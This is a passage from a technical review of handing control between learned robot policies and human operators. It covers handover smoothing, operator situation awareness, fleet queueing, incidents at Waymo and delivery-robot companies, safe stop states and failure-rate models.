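Here t₀ is the moment of the switch. Suppose the robot is at 100 mm and the handle at 150 mm. The first command is 100 mm, so the robot does not move. When the operator moves the handle to 160 mm, the robot goes to 110 mm.

The value of x_robot(t₀) can be the robot's measured position or its last commanded position, and the choice matters during contact. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses the measured pose of a robot hand, while *EGOWILD2DEX* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the last command. A compliant arm presses on a wall only while its commanded position lies behind the surface, so setting x_robot(t₀) to the measured position would drop the force to zero. In a robot hand, the same change could loosen the grip. Using the last command keeps the force, which is usually better unless the robot was already pressing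 too hard.

The drawback of anchoring is that the offset remains. A handle that starts 5 cm to the right reaches the right end of its range 5 cm early, and the operator then has to disconnect it and move it back. Fingers have less room to move. If the robot's finger is bent by 60 degrees and the operator's by 20 at the switch, the operator can fully straighten their finger but leave the robot's bent by 40 degrees, perhaps still holding the mug. Lin and colleagues therefore have operators briefly line up their hands with the robot's before the switch.

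### Refusing to switch until the poses match

The software can also refuse to switch while the mismatch is too large. It allows the switch only if

‖x_hand − x_last‖ ≤ ε and θ ≤ θ_max

where ε is the largest allowed distance, θ is the angle between the handle's orientation and the robot's, and θ_max is the largest allowed angle. A tolerance of 5 mm limits the jump to 5 mm, but within one 2-millisecond cycle that still asks for 2.5 m/s. A blend of 0.2 seconds reduces it to 25 mm/s, so a tolerance and a short blend work well together.

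Aligning the operator's pose with the robot's takes time, as it did for the bolting operator. Zhu and colleagues show the two poses side by side on a screen to make alignment easier.

Motors can do the aligning instead. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, built hand-held arms whose joints match those of the robot. While the policy controls the robot, motors move these arms to follow its commands, updating 100 times a second. When the operator touches a grip, the robot follows the operator, and the motors only support the hand-held arm's weight. In the version for a two-armed robot on wheels, the parts for one hand-held arm and its accessories cost about $1,257. Even with the arms aligned, that robot's software blends the commands over two seconds.

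### Tests on a robot with two dexterous hands

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, tested the switch on a robot with two arms and two 21-joint hands. Their method, HandITL, applies anchoring to the fingertips: it measures how each of the operator's fingertips has moved relative to the wrist since the switch, then looks for robot finger angles that produce the same change. The search also avoids sudden movements and collisions between fingers. When the operator pinches, HandITL prioritizes closing the robot's pinch, which should reduce the trouble with leftover offsets.

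In the first experiment, the operator had the robot firmly grip a drill or a bread clip, then handed control to the software and took it back three times in each of ten trials. With direct switching, the robot immediately copied the operator's hand, which often made it drop the object or loosen its finger on the drill's trigger. With HandITL, the robot kept its grip in nearly all trials. The operator's own movement caused the only failure with the bread clip, after a successful switch.

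Compared with direct switching, HandITL reduced the average jump in the hand's joint commands by 99.8% on the bread clip and 99.0% on the drill. Simple anchoring of the finger joints reduced the jump on the bread clip by about 86%. In theory, anchoring leaves no jump, so the remaining jump probably came from the operator's movement during the first control step or from a gap between the measured and commanded positions of the fingers.

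A second experiment tested how well people could work with the robot's hands after the switch. Two operators each made five attempts at each task with each method. They were already in control when an attempt began.

| Method | Time to pick and place parts | Repeated grasps in 10 attempts | Time to pick up a drill | Attempts in which the drill's trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | 52.9 s | 8 | 15.5 s | 10 of 10 |
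| Simple anchoring of the joints | 56.7 s | 9 | 17.3 s | 8 of 10 |
| Step-by-step conversion of fingertip movements | 68.0 s | 14 | 19.4 s | 7 of 10 |
| HandITL | 42.8 s | 1 | 14.4 s | 8 of 10 |

The researchers report an 87.5% reduction in grasp failures, from eight repeated grasps to one. The difference is large, but it comes from ten attempts with each method and does not measure the switch itself. Most of the time saved came from one operator, whose time fell from 62 to 46 seconds, while the other's fell from 44 to 40.

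Direct teleoperation was better than HandITL at pressing the drill's trigger. The researchers explain that HandITL moves the fingers slightly differently from direct copying, so operators who could not feel the trigger sometimes needed a moment to adapt. The evidence for HandITL is therefore stronger during the switch to human control than afterwards, and simple anchoring does not seem to help people work once they have control.

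### Making the correction

During the correction, the software must not work against the operator. In Ai and colleagues' system, touching either grip gives the operator control of both arms, the torso, the wheels and the grippers together. If the policy still controlled the wheels, it might drive the robot away from a shelf while the operator was reaching for it. Across four household tasks, movements of the wheeled base made up an average of 34% of the body-part activity the researchers counted during corrections.

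An operator may want to correct only part of the movement. In HandITL's second mode, the policy keeps steering the arm while the software adds the operator's wrist velocity to the policy's motion. When the operator's hand stops, the correction fades to zero, so no offset builds up. Policies trained on these small corrections generally did better than those trained on full takeovers.

A mismatch between the operator's hand and the robot's when control switches also makes the recordings less useful for training. Zhu and colleagues note that in the first movements, the operator may be matching their hand to the robot's instead of fixing the error. A policy that imitates these movements would learn something unrelated to the task.

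### Returning control to the software

Before the return, four conditions should hold:

- The operator has corrected the error and left the robot in a situation that the policy can handle.
- The robot can hold still without doing harm while the policy plans.
- The operator has deliberately given up control.
- The policy has made a new plan from current camera images.

The rules for taking and returning control can differ. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the operator can take control without the software's agreement, but the software gets it back only when both agree. This prevents the operator from losing control during a correction because a monitor's score has improved.

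Plans from before the correction are dangerous because they assume that nothing has changed. Zhu and colleagues' policy predicts 32 steps at a time and carries out 25 of them, about 0.8 seconds of movement at 30 steps per second. Suppose the operator has moved the arm 12 cm during the correction and the software then resumes the old plan. The next target lies about 12 cm away, and reaching it in one step would take

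0.12 m / (1/30 s) = 3.6 m/s

If the autonomy resumes its old path when the operator hands back control, the command jumps again, in the opposite direction. Even a slow, smooth return to that path could knock over a mug that the operator has just put in place.

Ai and colleagues' software for their single-arm robot discards pending plans when the operator takes over and again when the policy regains control. The robot then holds still until the policy has produced a plan from the new situation. Before the motors start following the policy again, the software sets their target to the current position of the hand-held arm, which could otherwise jerk in the operator's hand.

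### Keeping control from flickering

If a monitor uses the same score threshold to hand control to the operator and to return it to the software, control can switch several times a second. With a threshold of 0.30, for example, a score that goes 0.28, 0.32, 0.29, 0.31 switches control three times. If the software takes control back only when the score falls below 0.15, control switches once and stays with the operator. Engineers call this gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. The policy has to keep making predictions while the operator steers so that the monitor can keep computing the score.

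Ai and colleagues apply the same idea to the sensor that detects the operator's touch. The signal must exceed 195 units to start a takeover and fall below 117 to end one, and each change needs three readings in a row. Control then stays with the operator for another 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the robot. This lets the operator shift their grip mid-correction without returning control to the policy.

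Setting a minimum takeover duration also reduces switching, but it takes more of the operator's time, so it suits an operator with one robot better than one with ten. *AURA* (2026) measured this trade-off in 29 simulated scenarios of robots navigating city streets. When the minimum rose from 0.2 seconds to between one and three seconds, takeovers became less frequent but people were in control for longer.

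Ai and colleagues' design handles sensor failure in a way that would be risky outside a laboratory. If the touch sensor comes loose or its data are more than half a second old, the software treats the grip as untouched and gives the robot back to the policy, unless the operator is also using another control. A cable that broke during a correction could therefore return control to the policy that had just failed. In most tasks, it would be better for the robot to hold its position.

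### When the link fails while the operator is steering

When the communication link fails, the robot loses its operator and has to act alone, the reverse of the usual fallback. A timer can detect the loss, and the robot can then hold its position, get help from software or finish the movement.

The simplest response is to hold, as the bolting robot does. Lin and colleagues' system holds the last safe command or stops when it loses track of the operator's hand. Holding works while nothing else moves, but a tool that presses on a moving surface may need to retreat instead.

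The system in *HELP* includes a small VLA model that assists the operator during short interruptions, when commands arrive late or go missing. The operator's latest commands still guide the movement, so the operator gives up less control than in a switch to full autonomy.

The most ambitious option is for the robot to finish the movement by itself. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt2Auto* with a robot arm that drew on a whiteboard, a simple stand-in for remote surgery. An operator at a console steered the arm to draw a complete treble clef, and the software learned the shape from this one example. The operator then began a second clef next to it, with a different size and angle. Partway through, the researchers deliberately cut the network transmission, and the robot finished the drawing.

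The software describes each point by its distance and direction from the start of the drawing, so the position of the clef on the board doesn't matter. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty, predicts the next small movement from the last ten points. To find the size of the new drawing, the software compares it with the example at several checkpoints:

λ = (1/C) · Σ r_i / ř_i

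C is the number of checkpoints reached so far, r_i is the distance from the start in the new drawing, and ř_i is the distance in the example. If the distances are 60, 90 and 120 mm in the new drawing and 40, 60 and 80 mm in the example, λ is 1.5, and the robot draws the rest 1.5 times as large as the example.

The experiment shows that a robot can take over smoothly from an operator, but it is weak evidence that robots should do so in surgery. The researchers show one run and give no success rate. Unlike tissue, a whiteboard does not move or bleed, and a wrong line on it does no harm. The researchers also acknowledge that the method has difficulty with tasks that involve a lot of contact.

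The method depends on recognising what the operator was doing. When there are several known shapes, it picks the one closest to the unfinished movement, and the researchers warn that a short beginning can be ambiguous. If the operator had started something new, the robot might finish the wrong movement with high confidence. The stopping rule is also too weak for risky work, because high uncertainty stops the robot only if its position also meets a second condition.

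Continuing is therefore easiest to justify when the rest of the movement is already fixed, the surroundings are unlikely to change and stopping halfway would do harm. A robot halfway through laying a bead of sealant may meet these conditions, but one feeling for the edge of a jammed valve does not, because its next movement depends on what the operator sees.

When the link comes back, the software must treat the reconnection as a new handover. Suppose the link was down for three seconds while the robot held still and the operator kept moving the handle at 20 mm/s. The handle is now 60 mm ahead of the robot, and the first live command would make the robot jump, as in a careless handover. The robot should also discard commands that arrive late, since the operator sent them without seeing what the robot was doing.

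## Whether the operator can take over well

An operator who has just turned from another screen does not know what has gone wrong, even if control switches smoothly. To take over well, they need situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening at the robot, what it means and what will happen next. When a mug misses its hook, the operator has to notice that the mug is tilted, work out that its handle is wedged against the hook, and foresee that it will fall if the gripper opens.

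### Why supervising is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

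Watching is hard because little happens. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally moved two steps at once. They missed more of these double steps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge used such findings to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching well when almost nothing changes.

Taking over is hard because skills fade, and an operator who steers for two minutes a week gets less than two hours of practice a year. Bainbridge also pointed out that people learn how a machine behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so someone who only watches may never learn this.

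A machine usually fails because something unusual has happened, so the operator who takes over needs more skill and more time to think than normal work requires. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault. If a tool slowly works loose in its holder, a force controller may compensate for the play until it reaches its limit, and the operator learns of the fault only when there is little room left to correct it.

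Bainbridge proposed giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

### What later experiments confirmed and qualified

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software monitored the engine gauges. People missed many more of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They caught nearly all of the failures when monitoring the gauges was their only task. Inattention therefore depends on what else the operator has to do, so operators who fill in forms or watch other robots between a robot's requests for help may miss more failures.

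In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) compared several levels of automation in a route-choosing task. After the software failed, people who had used full automation took longer to decide than people who had made the decisions themselves. The full-automation group had noticed the facts about as well but understood them less. People who had kept some part in the decisions lost less understanding, which supports the step-by-step approval in the bolting system.

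In a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but worsened people's response to failures. That response worsened most when the software went from presenting information to choosing the action.

Evidence from professionals is more mixed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the trade-off among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Professional training, teamwork and procedures may protect operators in ways that an hour-long laboratory study cannot reproduce.

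Some skills also last longer than Bainbridge feared. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the moving map and recognising instrument failures. If the same holds for telerobots, operators need to practise working out why a robot has stopped as well as using the hand controller.

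### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

Researchers have timed takeovers mostly in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then ask the driver to take over. A driver can put both hands on the wheel before knowing why the car asked, so the measured time depends on which action stops the timer. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, for example, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) stopped it when the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel. They distinguish takeover time from takeover quality, which researchers measure by how close the car comes to a collision or how sharply it accelerates.

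Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on control transitions. They measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake by more than 10%. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases that they cite, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In another 1,143 cases, from four vehicle manufacturers, the mean was only 1.14 seconds, probably because the test drivers were already watching the road.

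Even the stricter definition of takeover time measures when the driver acts, and a startled driver can brake hard without understanding the scene. Takeover time is therefore at best a lower limit on the time needed to understand it.

Some drivers also take much longer than the average. In one study in the review, older drivers who had been reading needed an average of 4.3 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds. Two standard deviations above the mean is about 8 seconds, and some drivers would need still longer because takeover times have a long tail on the slow side.

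People also respond faster when they have less time. Drivers took over in 2.1 seconds on average with a 3-second warning and in 3.5 seconds with an 11-second warning. But short warnings tend to make takeovers hurried and worse. Very long warnings help little more, and drivers may mistake them for false alarms. Gomaa and colleagues, who tested warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, recommend longer ones for harmless events in busy surroundings and shorter ones for hazards in simple surroundings.

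Liang and colleagues suggest setting the warning time to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. From ten studies they calculated a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a mean buffer of 6 seconds. The buffer may be too short, because in eight of the ten studies the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the researchers could not tell whether more time would have helped.

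Runtime monitors for robots give much less warning than this. Even ReAP's best average warning, 2.4 seconds in a 30-second run, is shorter than the average driver takes to make a first deliberate input.

### Seeing the robot's surroundings through a camera

Remote operators probably need more time to take over than car drivers, who see the road directly and feel the car brake. A remote operator sees only what the cameras show, often with poor depth cues and some delay, and feels contact only if the controls can reproduce it.

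*How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) tested people in a position closer to the remote operator's. After watching animated clips of a three-lane road on a monitor, 34 people placed the surrounding cars on a plan. Their placement improved with clip length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgement of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

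The bolting operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to take manual control, but had been following the task and already knew what was wrong. An operator coming from other work would also have to work out what is happening in the scene, so 10 to 30 seconds before the first useful movement seems a reasonable guess. The robot has to hold still safely for that long.

A well-designed screen can shorten the delay. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts with at least a year's experience of remote operation what the screen should show at each stage. The experts rated 57 items from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). Five of the experts rated the items for an operator who steers the vehicle remotely.

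| Item on the screen | While the vehicle drives itself | During the handover | While the operator steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live camera picture | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Who has control | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Network quality | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Steering angle | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Occupied seats | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Explanation of the software's behaviour | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Engine speed | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

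The experts wanted some information mainly during the handover, such as how many people are on board and why the software is behaving as it is. For a robot arm, the equivalent would probably be what the gripper is holding, which step failed and what the software has already tried. The other four experts considered an operator who only gives the vehicle instructions. They gave more weight to the map and route and less to steering angle and sound.

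Wolf and Diermeyer then tested two versions of a screen with 36 people, who guided a car through a series of photographs by clicking on the road. One version showed every item throughout. The other showed fewer items while the car drove itself and added the rest when the car needed help. With the second version, people finished in 65 seconds on average instead of 77 and rated it easier to use, but they misclicked 14 times instead of 10.

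The gain in speed is weak evidence for the shorter display. Everyone used the full version first, then repeated the same scenario with the shorter one, so practice could explain much of the difference. The participants were mostly young drivers with no training as remote operators, and no car moved while they decided.

### When novices and experts step in

An operator also has to judge whether a robot in difficulty needs help or will recover by itself. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied this with 27 people who supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics, and five had substantial experience with the simulator or with robots.

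In each tunnel, the robot ran into trouble at a point the researchers had chosen, such as a narrow passage, a dead end or a steep slope. Participants could step in once, by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The robot's movements came from a recording, so everyone saw the same scene until they acted. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done with each person's waypoint and measured how much of the tunnel it explored.

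Novices stepped in earlier than the other two groups, reacting to obvious signs such as a robot that had stopped near a wall. More experienced people gave the robot time to free itself. One participant with some experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes recovered on its own in that time.

Users with more experience also gave better help. The robot explored more of the tunnel after experienced and intermediate users stepped in than it did alone, but it did not do measurably better after novices stepped in. In one tunnel, novices and intermediate users sent the robot into the narrow passage that was causing the trouble. In another, the robot did better without help. Its one real mistake there was choosing a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few people noticed.

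Novices seemed overconfident. Nineteen people rated their confidence out of 10, and novices averaged 7.0, experienced users 6.8 and intermediate users 4.2. A company that lets operators decide when they are ready would probably put some in charge too early.

Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help instead of leaving the decision to them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that experts prefer to decide for themselves, but they found no significant effect of expertise on this preference. With five experts, their test could have detected only a very large effect. The published statistics also overstate the certainty of the finding on timing, because the analysis treats each person's four runs as if they came from four different people.

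The study did not test whether requests from the robot would improve operators' timing. Such requests might help novices most, since novices acted too soon on signs that meant little. But a novice who answers a request at the right moment can still put the waypoint in the wrong place.

### Operator error at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

Skilled operators make mistakes too, as a public competition showed in June 2015. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited more than 20 teams to Pomona, California, to send robots through a mock disaster site. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. While the robot was indoors, the organisers interrupted its link to the operators for up to 30 seconds at a time so that teams could not rely on steering every movement.

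Many robots fell at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals. Christopher Atkeson and colleagues, whose own robot completed its runs without falling, concluded in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals?* that operator mistakes were the greatest threat to the robots' stability. MIT's robot, for example, fell while getting out of its car because its operators had forgotten to take it out of driving mode.

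These operators had practised for months, knew their robots well and usually worked several to a robot, but they still left out steps under time pressure. Software can catch a forgotten mode change by blocking the next movement until the settings match it. Atkeson and colleagues recommended designing robots both to prevent operator errors and to survive them. Similar protection would have helped in the bolting trials, where the operator did not notice that the arm was about to hit itself.

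### How many robots one operator can back up

In a fleet, the operator may be busy with another robot when a request arrives. Suppose one operator backs up 20 robots, each robot requests help once an hour on average, and each request takes 2 minutes. The work adds up to 40 minutes in every hour, so the operator is busy two thirds of the time. The average wait before the operator starts on a request follows from a standard result in queueing theory:

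W = s · ρ / (1 − ρ), with ρ = λ · s

Here λ is the number of requests per hour, s is the average time per request and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. When ρ is 2/3, W is 2 × (2/3) / (1/3) = 4 minutes. A robot waits twice as long as its problem takes to solve, although the operator is idle a third of the time.

The wait grows slowly at first and then very fast.

| Robots | Requests per robot per hour | Time per request | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait |
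|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 min | 33% | 1 min |
| 20 | 1 | 2 min | 67% | 4 min |
| 25 | 1 | 2 min | 83% | 10 min |
| 28 | 1 | 2 min | 93% | 28 min |
| 20 | 1 | 1 min | 33% | 30 s |
| 20 | 3 | 2 min | would need 200% | grows without end |

In the last row, 60 requests arrive in an hour and the operator can answer 30, so the queue grows by 30 every hour.

The formula assumes that one operator answers requests in order and that requests arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that their lengths vary, with many short requests and a few long ones. If every request took exactly 2 minutes, the average wait with 20 robots would be 2 minutes instead of 4.

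In a real fleet, a robot that is waiting for help also makes no further requests. With 20 robots, this shortens the average wait from 4 to about 2.5 minutes and keeps the queue from growing without end when requests triple. The queue then grows only until about ten robots, half the fleet, are standing still at any moment, because the other ten make 30 requests an hour, which is all the operator can answer.

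Robots wait less for help when operators share a queue, as in ARMADA, than when each operator has their own robots. With two operators and 40 robots, sharing cuts the average wait from 4 minutes to 1.6, because one operator can help when the other is busy. The drawback is that an operator is more likely to get a robot they have not seen that day, and so needs longer to understand the scene.

Halving the time per request to one minute cuts the wait from 4 minutes to 30 seconds, because each robot is served faster and fewer robots are ahead of it. This favors letting operators instruct robots instead of steering them. In *AURA*, an operator can type an instruction to a sidewalk robot, draw a path on its camera picture or draw an arrow for speed and direction, and the robot does the driving. *AURA* reports over 44% fewer takeovers under similar conditions. Handling a request by drawing a line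 should also take less time than steering for a minute, unless the operator spends most of that minute working out what is in the way.

### What delivery fleets report

The food-delivery company Woowa Brothers runs more than 20 delivery robots around one of its shops in Seoul. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that the robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human help, and that one remote operator can oversee more than 20 of them, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of the original level. These figures come from the company, as Lim (2026) also makes clear in *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*.

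Fewer interventions explain only part of the change. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, but the company's new system gives them a task only when a robot needs help. They no longer spend long stretches watching, which Bainbridge warned about, but they now start each task without having seen how the robot got into trouble.

The 99.2% is a share of distance, which is a poor measure of an operator's workload. The robots drive more than 7,000 kilometres a month on their own, so they cover roughly 56 kilometres with help. Over 14-hour days, that is about 130 metres an hour for the whole fleet, or two minutes of steering at walking pace. But a robot that waits five minutes at a blocked pavement and then drives ten metres under remote control adds only ten metres to the total. Lee doesn't report how many requests arrive per hour or how long they last, and the queue depends on both.

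The 20 robots assigned to one operator are also roughly the whole fleet, so the company has not yet shown how this ratio would work with 100 robots. A larger fleet would be easier in one respect, since several operators could share a queue. But the service operates within about 2.5 kilometres of one shop, and robots in unfamiliar districts would probably need more help.

In December 2026, the American company Serve Robotics published figures on the early rollout of a single learned policy that replaced its hand-written navigation rules. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that supervisors intervened a third less often and the robots moved more than 50% faster in crowded places. In the queue example, a third fewer requests would let one operator back up 30 robots instead of 20 with the same 4-minute wait. However, we can't calculate how many robots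 Serve's own supervisors can handle without the starting rate of interventions.

Rojas describes Serve as running more than 2,000 robots. Serve Robotics (2026) states in its second-quarter results that it has deployed more than 2,000 since 2021, but this total does not show how many work on a given day.

Company counts can also miss outside help. Rojas cites researchers who found online videos of pedestrians pushing stuck delivery robots free, and such rescues may never appear in the operator's records. A robot arm behind a shielded wall cannot get this kind of help.

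### When every robot asks at once

The queue formula fails when many robots get into trouble for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo gave its account three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. On an ordinary day this adds little work. During the power failure, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and these requests rose sharply. A backlog formed, some answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would give the cars information about power failures so that they could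 cross dark junctions more readily.

Most of the cars' software was working as designed. The requests overwhelmed the staff because they came at the same time, and under the formula, such a surge is practically impossible. If 20 robots each ask for help once an hour, independently, the chance that ten or more ask within the same two minutes is about one in 400 million. But if one event makes all 20 ask at once, a single operator who takes 2 minutes per robot reaches the last after 38 minutes, and the average wait is 19 minutes. To start on every request within 4 minutes, the company would need seven operators for a fleet that one can handle on a normal day.

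On 18 November 2026, one Waymo car blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and another broke down elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, which relies on press reports. Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet. It then paused the service at about 11 a.m., and the service was still paused at 3 p.m.

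Waymo knew the storm was coming, so it could withdraw cars before they got into trouble, which nobody could do before the power failure. The remaining cars still needed help that a remote operator may be unable to give. An operator can answer a question about a dark traffic light in seconds, but someone has to go and retrieve a car disabled by water.

Demand for delivery robots and their need for human help may both peak in bad weather. Kim Byung-oh, the head of Woowa Brothers' robotics laboratory, told Jeon Da-wit of the Korean outlet iNews24 in August 2026 that robots should take over deliveries in weather that is hard on human riders. He also said that his team was still improving the robots' driving in such weather.

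Robot arms in one building may all run the same learned policy, so an update that makes one arm miss its grasp can make all of them miss. A new batch of slightly larger bolts, a failed lamp or a network fault can stop a whole row of arms. Their runtime monitors can also raise false alarms together when a change in lighting makes every camera image look unfamiliar.

Sharing operators between sites helps only if the sites do not have the same problem at the same time. Operators in another city can help with a local power failure but not with a bad software update that went to every site. Companies can limit that risk by updating a few robots first and waiting before they update the rest.

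They can also let one answer apply to many robots. If 20 cars face dark traffic lights in the same district, the operator could make one decision for all of them. This saves the most time when the robots' situations are alike, but if the operator misses a difference between them, one hurried approval can repeat the same mistake across many cars.

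## Safe states, failure rates and rules

A robot that requests a human operator has to wait for one to respond. An operator who is switching from other work probably needs 10 to 30 seconds to make the first useful movement, and a queue can add minutes. Falling back on an operator is safe only if the robot can wait that long without causing harm.

### Where stopping is safe and where it is not

A robot arm that stops in free space can wait for hours, because its brakes hold the joints and nothing nearby depends on its next movement. In many other tasks, stopping creates a new danger.

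| What the robot is doing | What a plain stop can cause | What the robot needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Moving in free space | Usually nothing | Brakes that hold without power |
| Holding a load | The load falls | A gripper that stays closed without power |
| Holding a needle in tissue | The patient moves against the needle | An arm that yields, and a clinician in the room |
| Walking | The robot falls over | Time and power to kneel or sit down first |
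| Driving on a motorway | Another vehicle hits it from behind | Enough autonomy to pull over |

If a vacuum cup is holding a 5 kg part and the stop also cuts power to the pump, air leaks in and the part falls. A valve that traps the vacuum delays the fall, and a gripper held shut by a spring prevents it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, does not allow a machine to drop a piece when its power or communication link fails.

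If a robot arm rigidly holds a needle in an organ and a breath moves the organ by 10 mm, the tissue has to stretch or tear. An arm that yields sideways can follow the organ. Pulling the needle out can also start a bleed, so the fallback is a clinician at the bedside.

A walking robot that stops in mid-step tips over like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground and it leans by 1 degree, it reaches 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. No remote operator can intervene in that time, so the robot has to lower itself before requesting help.

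A car braking gently from 80 km/h, at 2.5 m/s², needs about 9 seconds and 100 metres to stop, and it then stands in a traffic lane. Germany's remote-driving rules, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), therefore define the safe state as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The car must be able to reach that place without its remote driver.

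### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The *Glossary* of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, explains what each category does to an arm.

| Category | Movement | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path | Cut immediately |
| 1 | The arm slows down along its path | Cut once the arm stands still |
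| 2 | The arm slows down along its path | Stays on |

A robot that holds still for an operator is normally in a category 2 stop, because the operator needs powered joints. This stop depends on a working controller, and the sensor maker wenglor warns in *Stop Category* that category 2 may not serve as a shutdown in the event of danger. A robot can therefore wait in category 2 while a separate circuit checks that it stays still, and switch to category 1 or 0 if it drifts. For a walking robot, category 0 may be the most dangerous choice.

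Engineers keep the safety stop separate from the learned policy, partly because a policy that has misread the scene may also misjudge the need to stop. The evidence for their reliability also differs. Universal Robots reports that an outside body, TÜV Rheinland, has certified its safety functions to performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a learned policy was equally reliable, a company would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 340 years for a single robot running continuously. It would have to start the test again each time it retrained the policy.

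The separate stop can be simple because it only checks fixed limits. The European Union requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Harm that breaks no limit, such as hot water poured over someone's hand, does not trigger the stop.

### A failure rate for the whole chain

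A simple model combines the robot, its monitor and the operator:

rate of harm = λ[(1 − d) + d(1 − h)]

The number of unrecovered failures per hour is λ[(1 − d) + d(1 − h)], which simplifies to λ(1 − dh). Here λ is the number of failures per hour, d is the chance that the system detects a failure in time, and h is the chance that the safe state and the operator together recover from a detected failure. The first term in the brackets covers failures that the system does not detect in time, and the second covers those that it detects but that the safe state and the operator do not recover from.

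If the robot fails once in 100 hours and d and h are both 0.95, the rate is

0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.000975 per hour

or about one unrecovered failure per 1,000 hours. Twenty robots that each work ten hours a day would have one roughly every five days.

Those values are optimistic for learned policies. ReAP, the monitor that warned early, caught about 80% of failures, and the operator in the *FailPoint-X* simulations finished 89% of the tasks. With these figures, the system has an unrecovered failure every 350 hours. People also make mistakes in familiar work. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study in which 67.6% of participants made an error while tightening five bolts by hand with a calibrated wrench.

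The table shows what different improvements achieve.

| Change | Failures per 1,000 hours | d | h | Hours between unrecovered failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1,030 |
| Perfect detection | 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 2,000 |
| Perfect recovery | 10 | 0.95 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Half as many failures | 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2,050 |
| Better detection and recovery | 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5,030 |
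| A tenth as many failures, weaker backup | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1,960 |

Halving the failure rate increases the time between unrecovered failures slightly more than perfecting either detection or recovery alone. The best result in the table comes from improving detection and recovery together, because a failure goes unrecovered if either one fails. If one is clearly worse, it should be improved first. For example, with d at 0.80 and h at 0.95, adding 0.05 to d gives 519 hours between unrecovered failures, while adding 0.05 to h gives 500.

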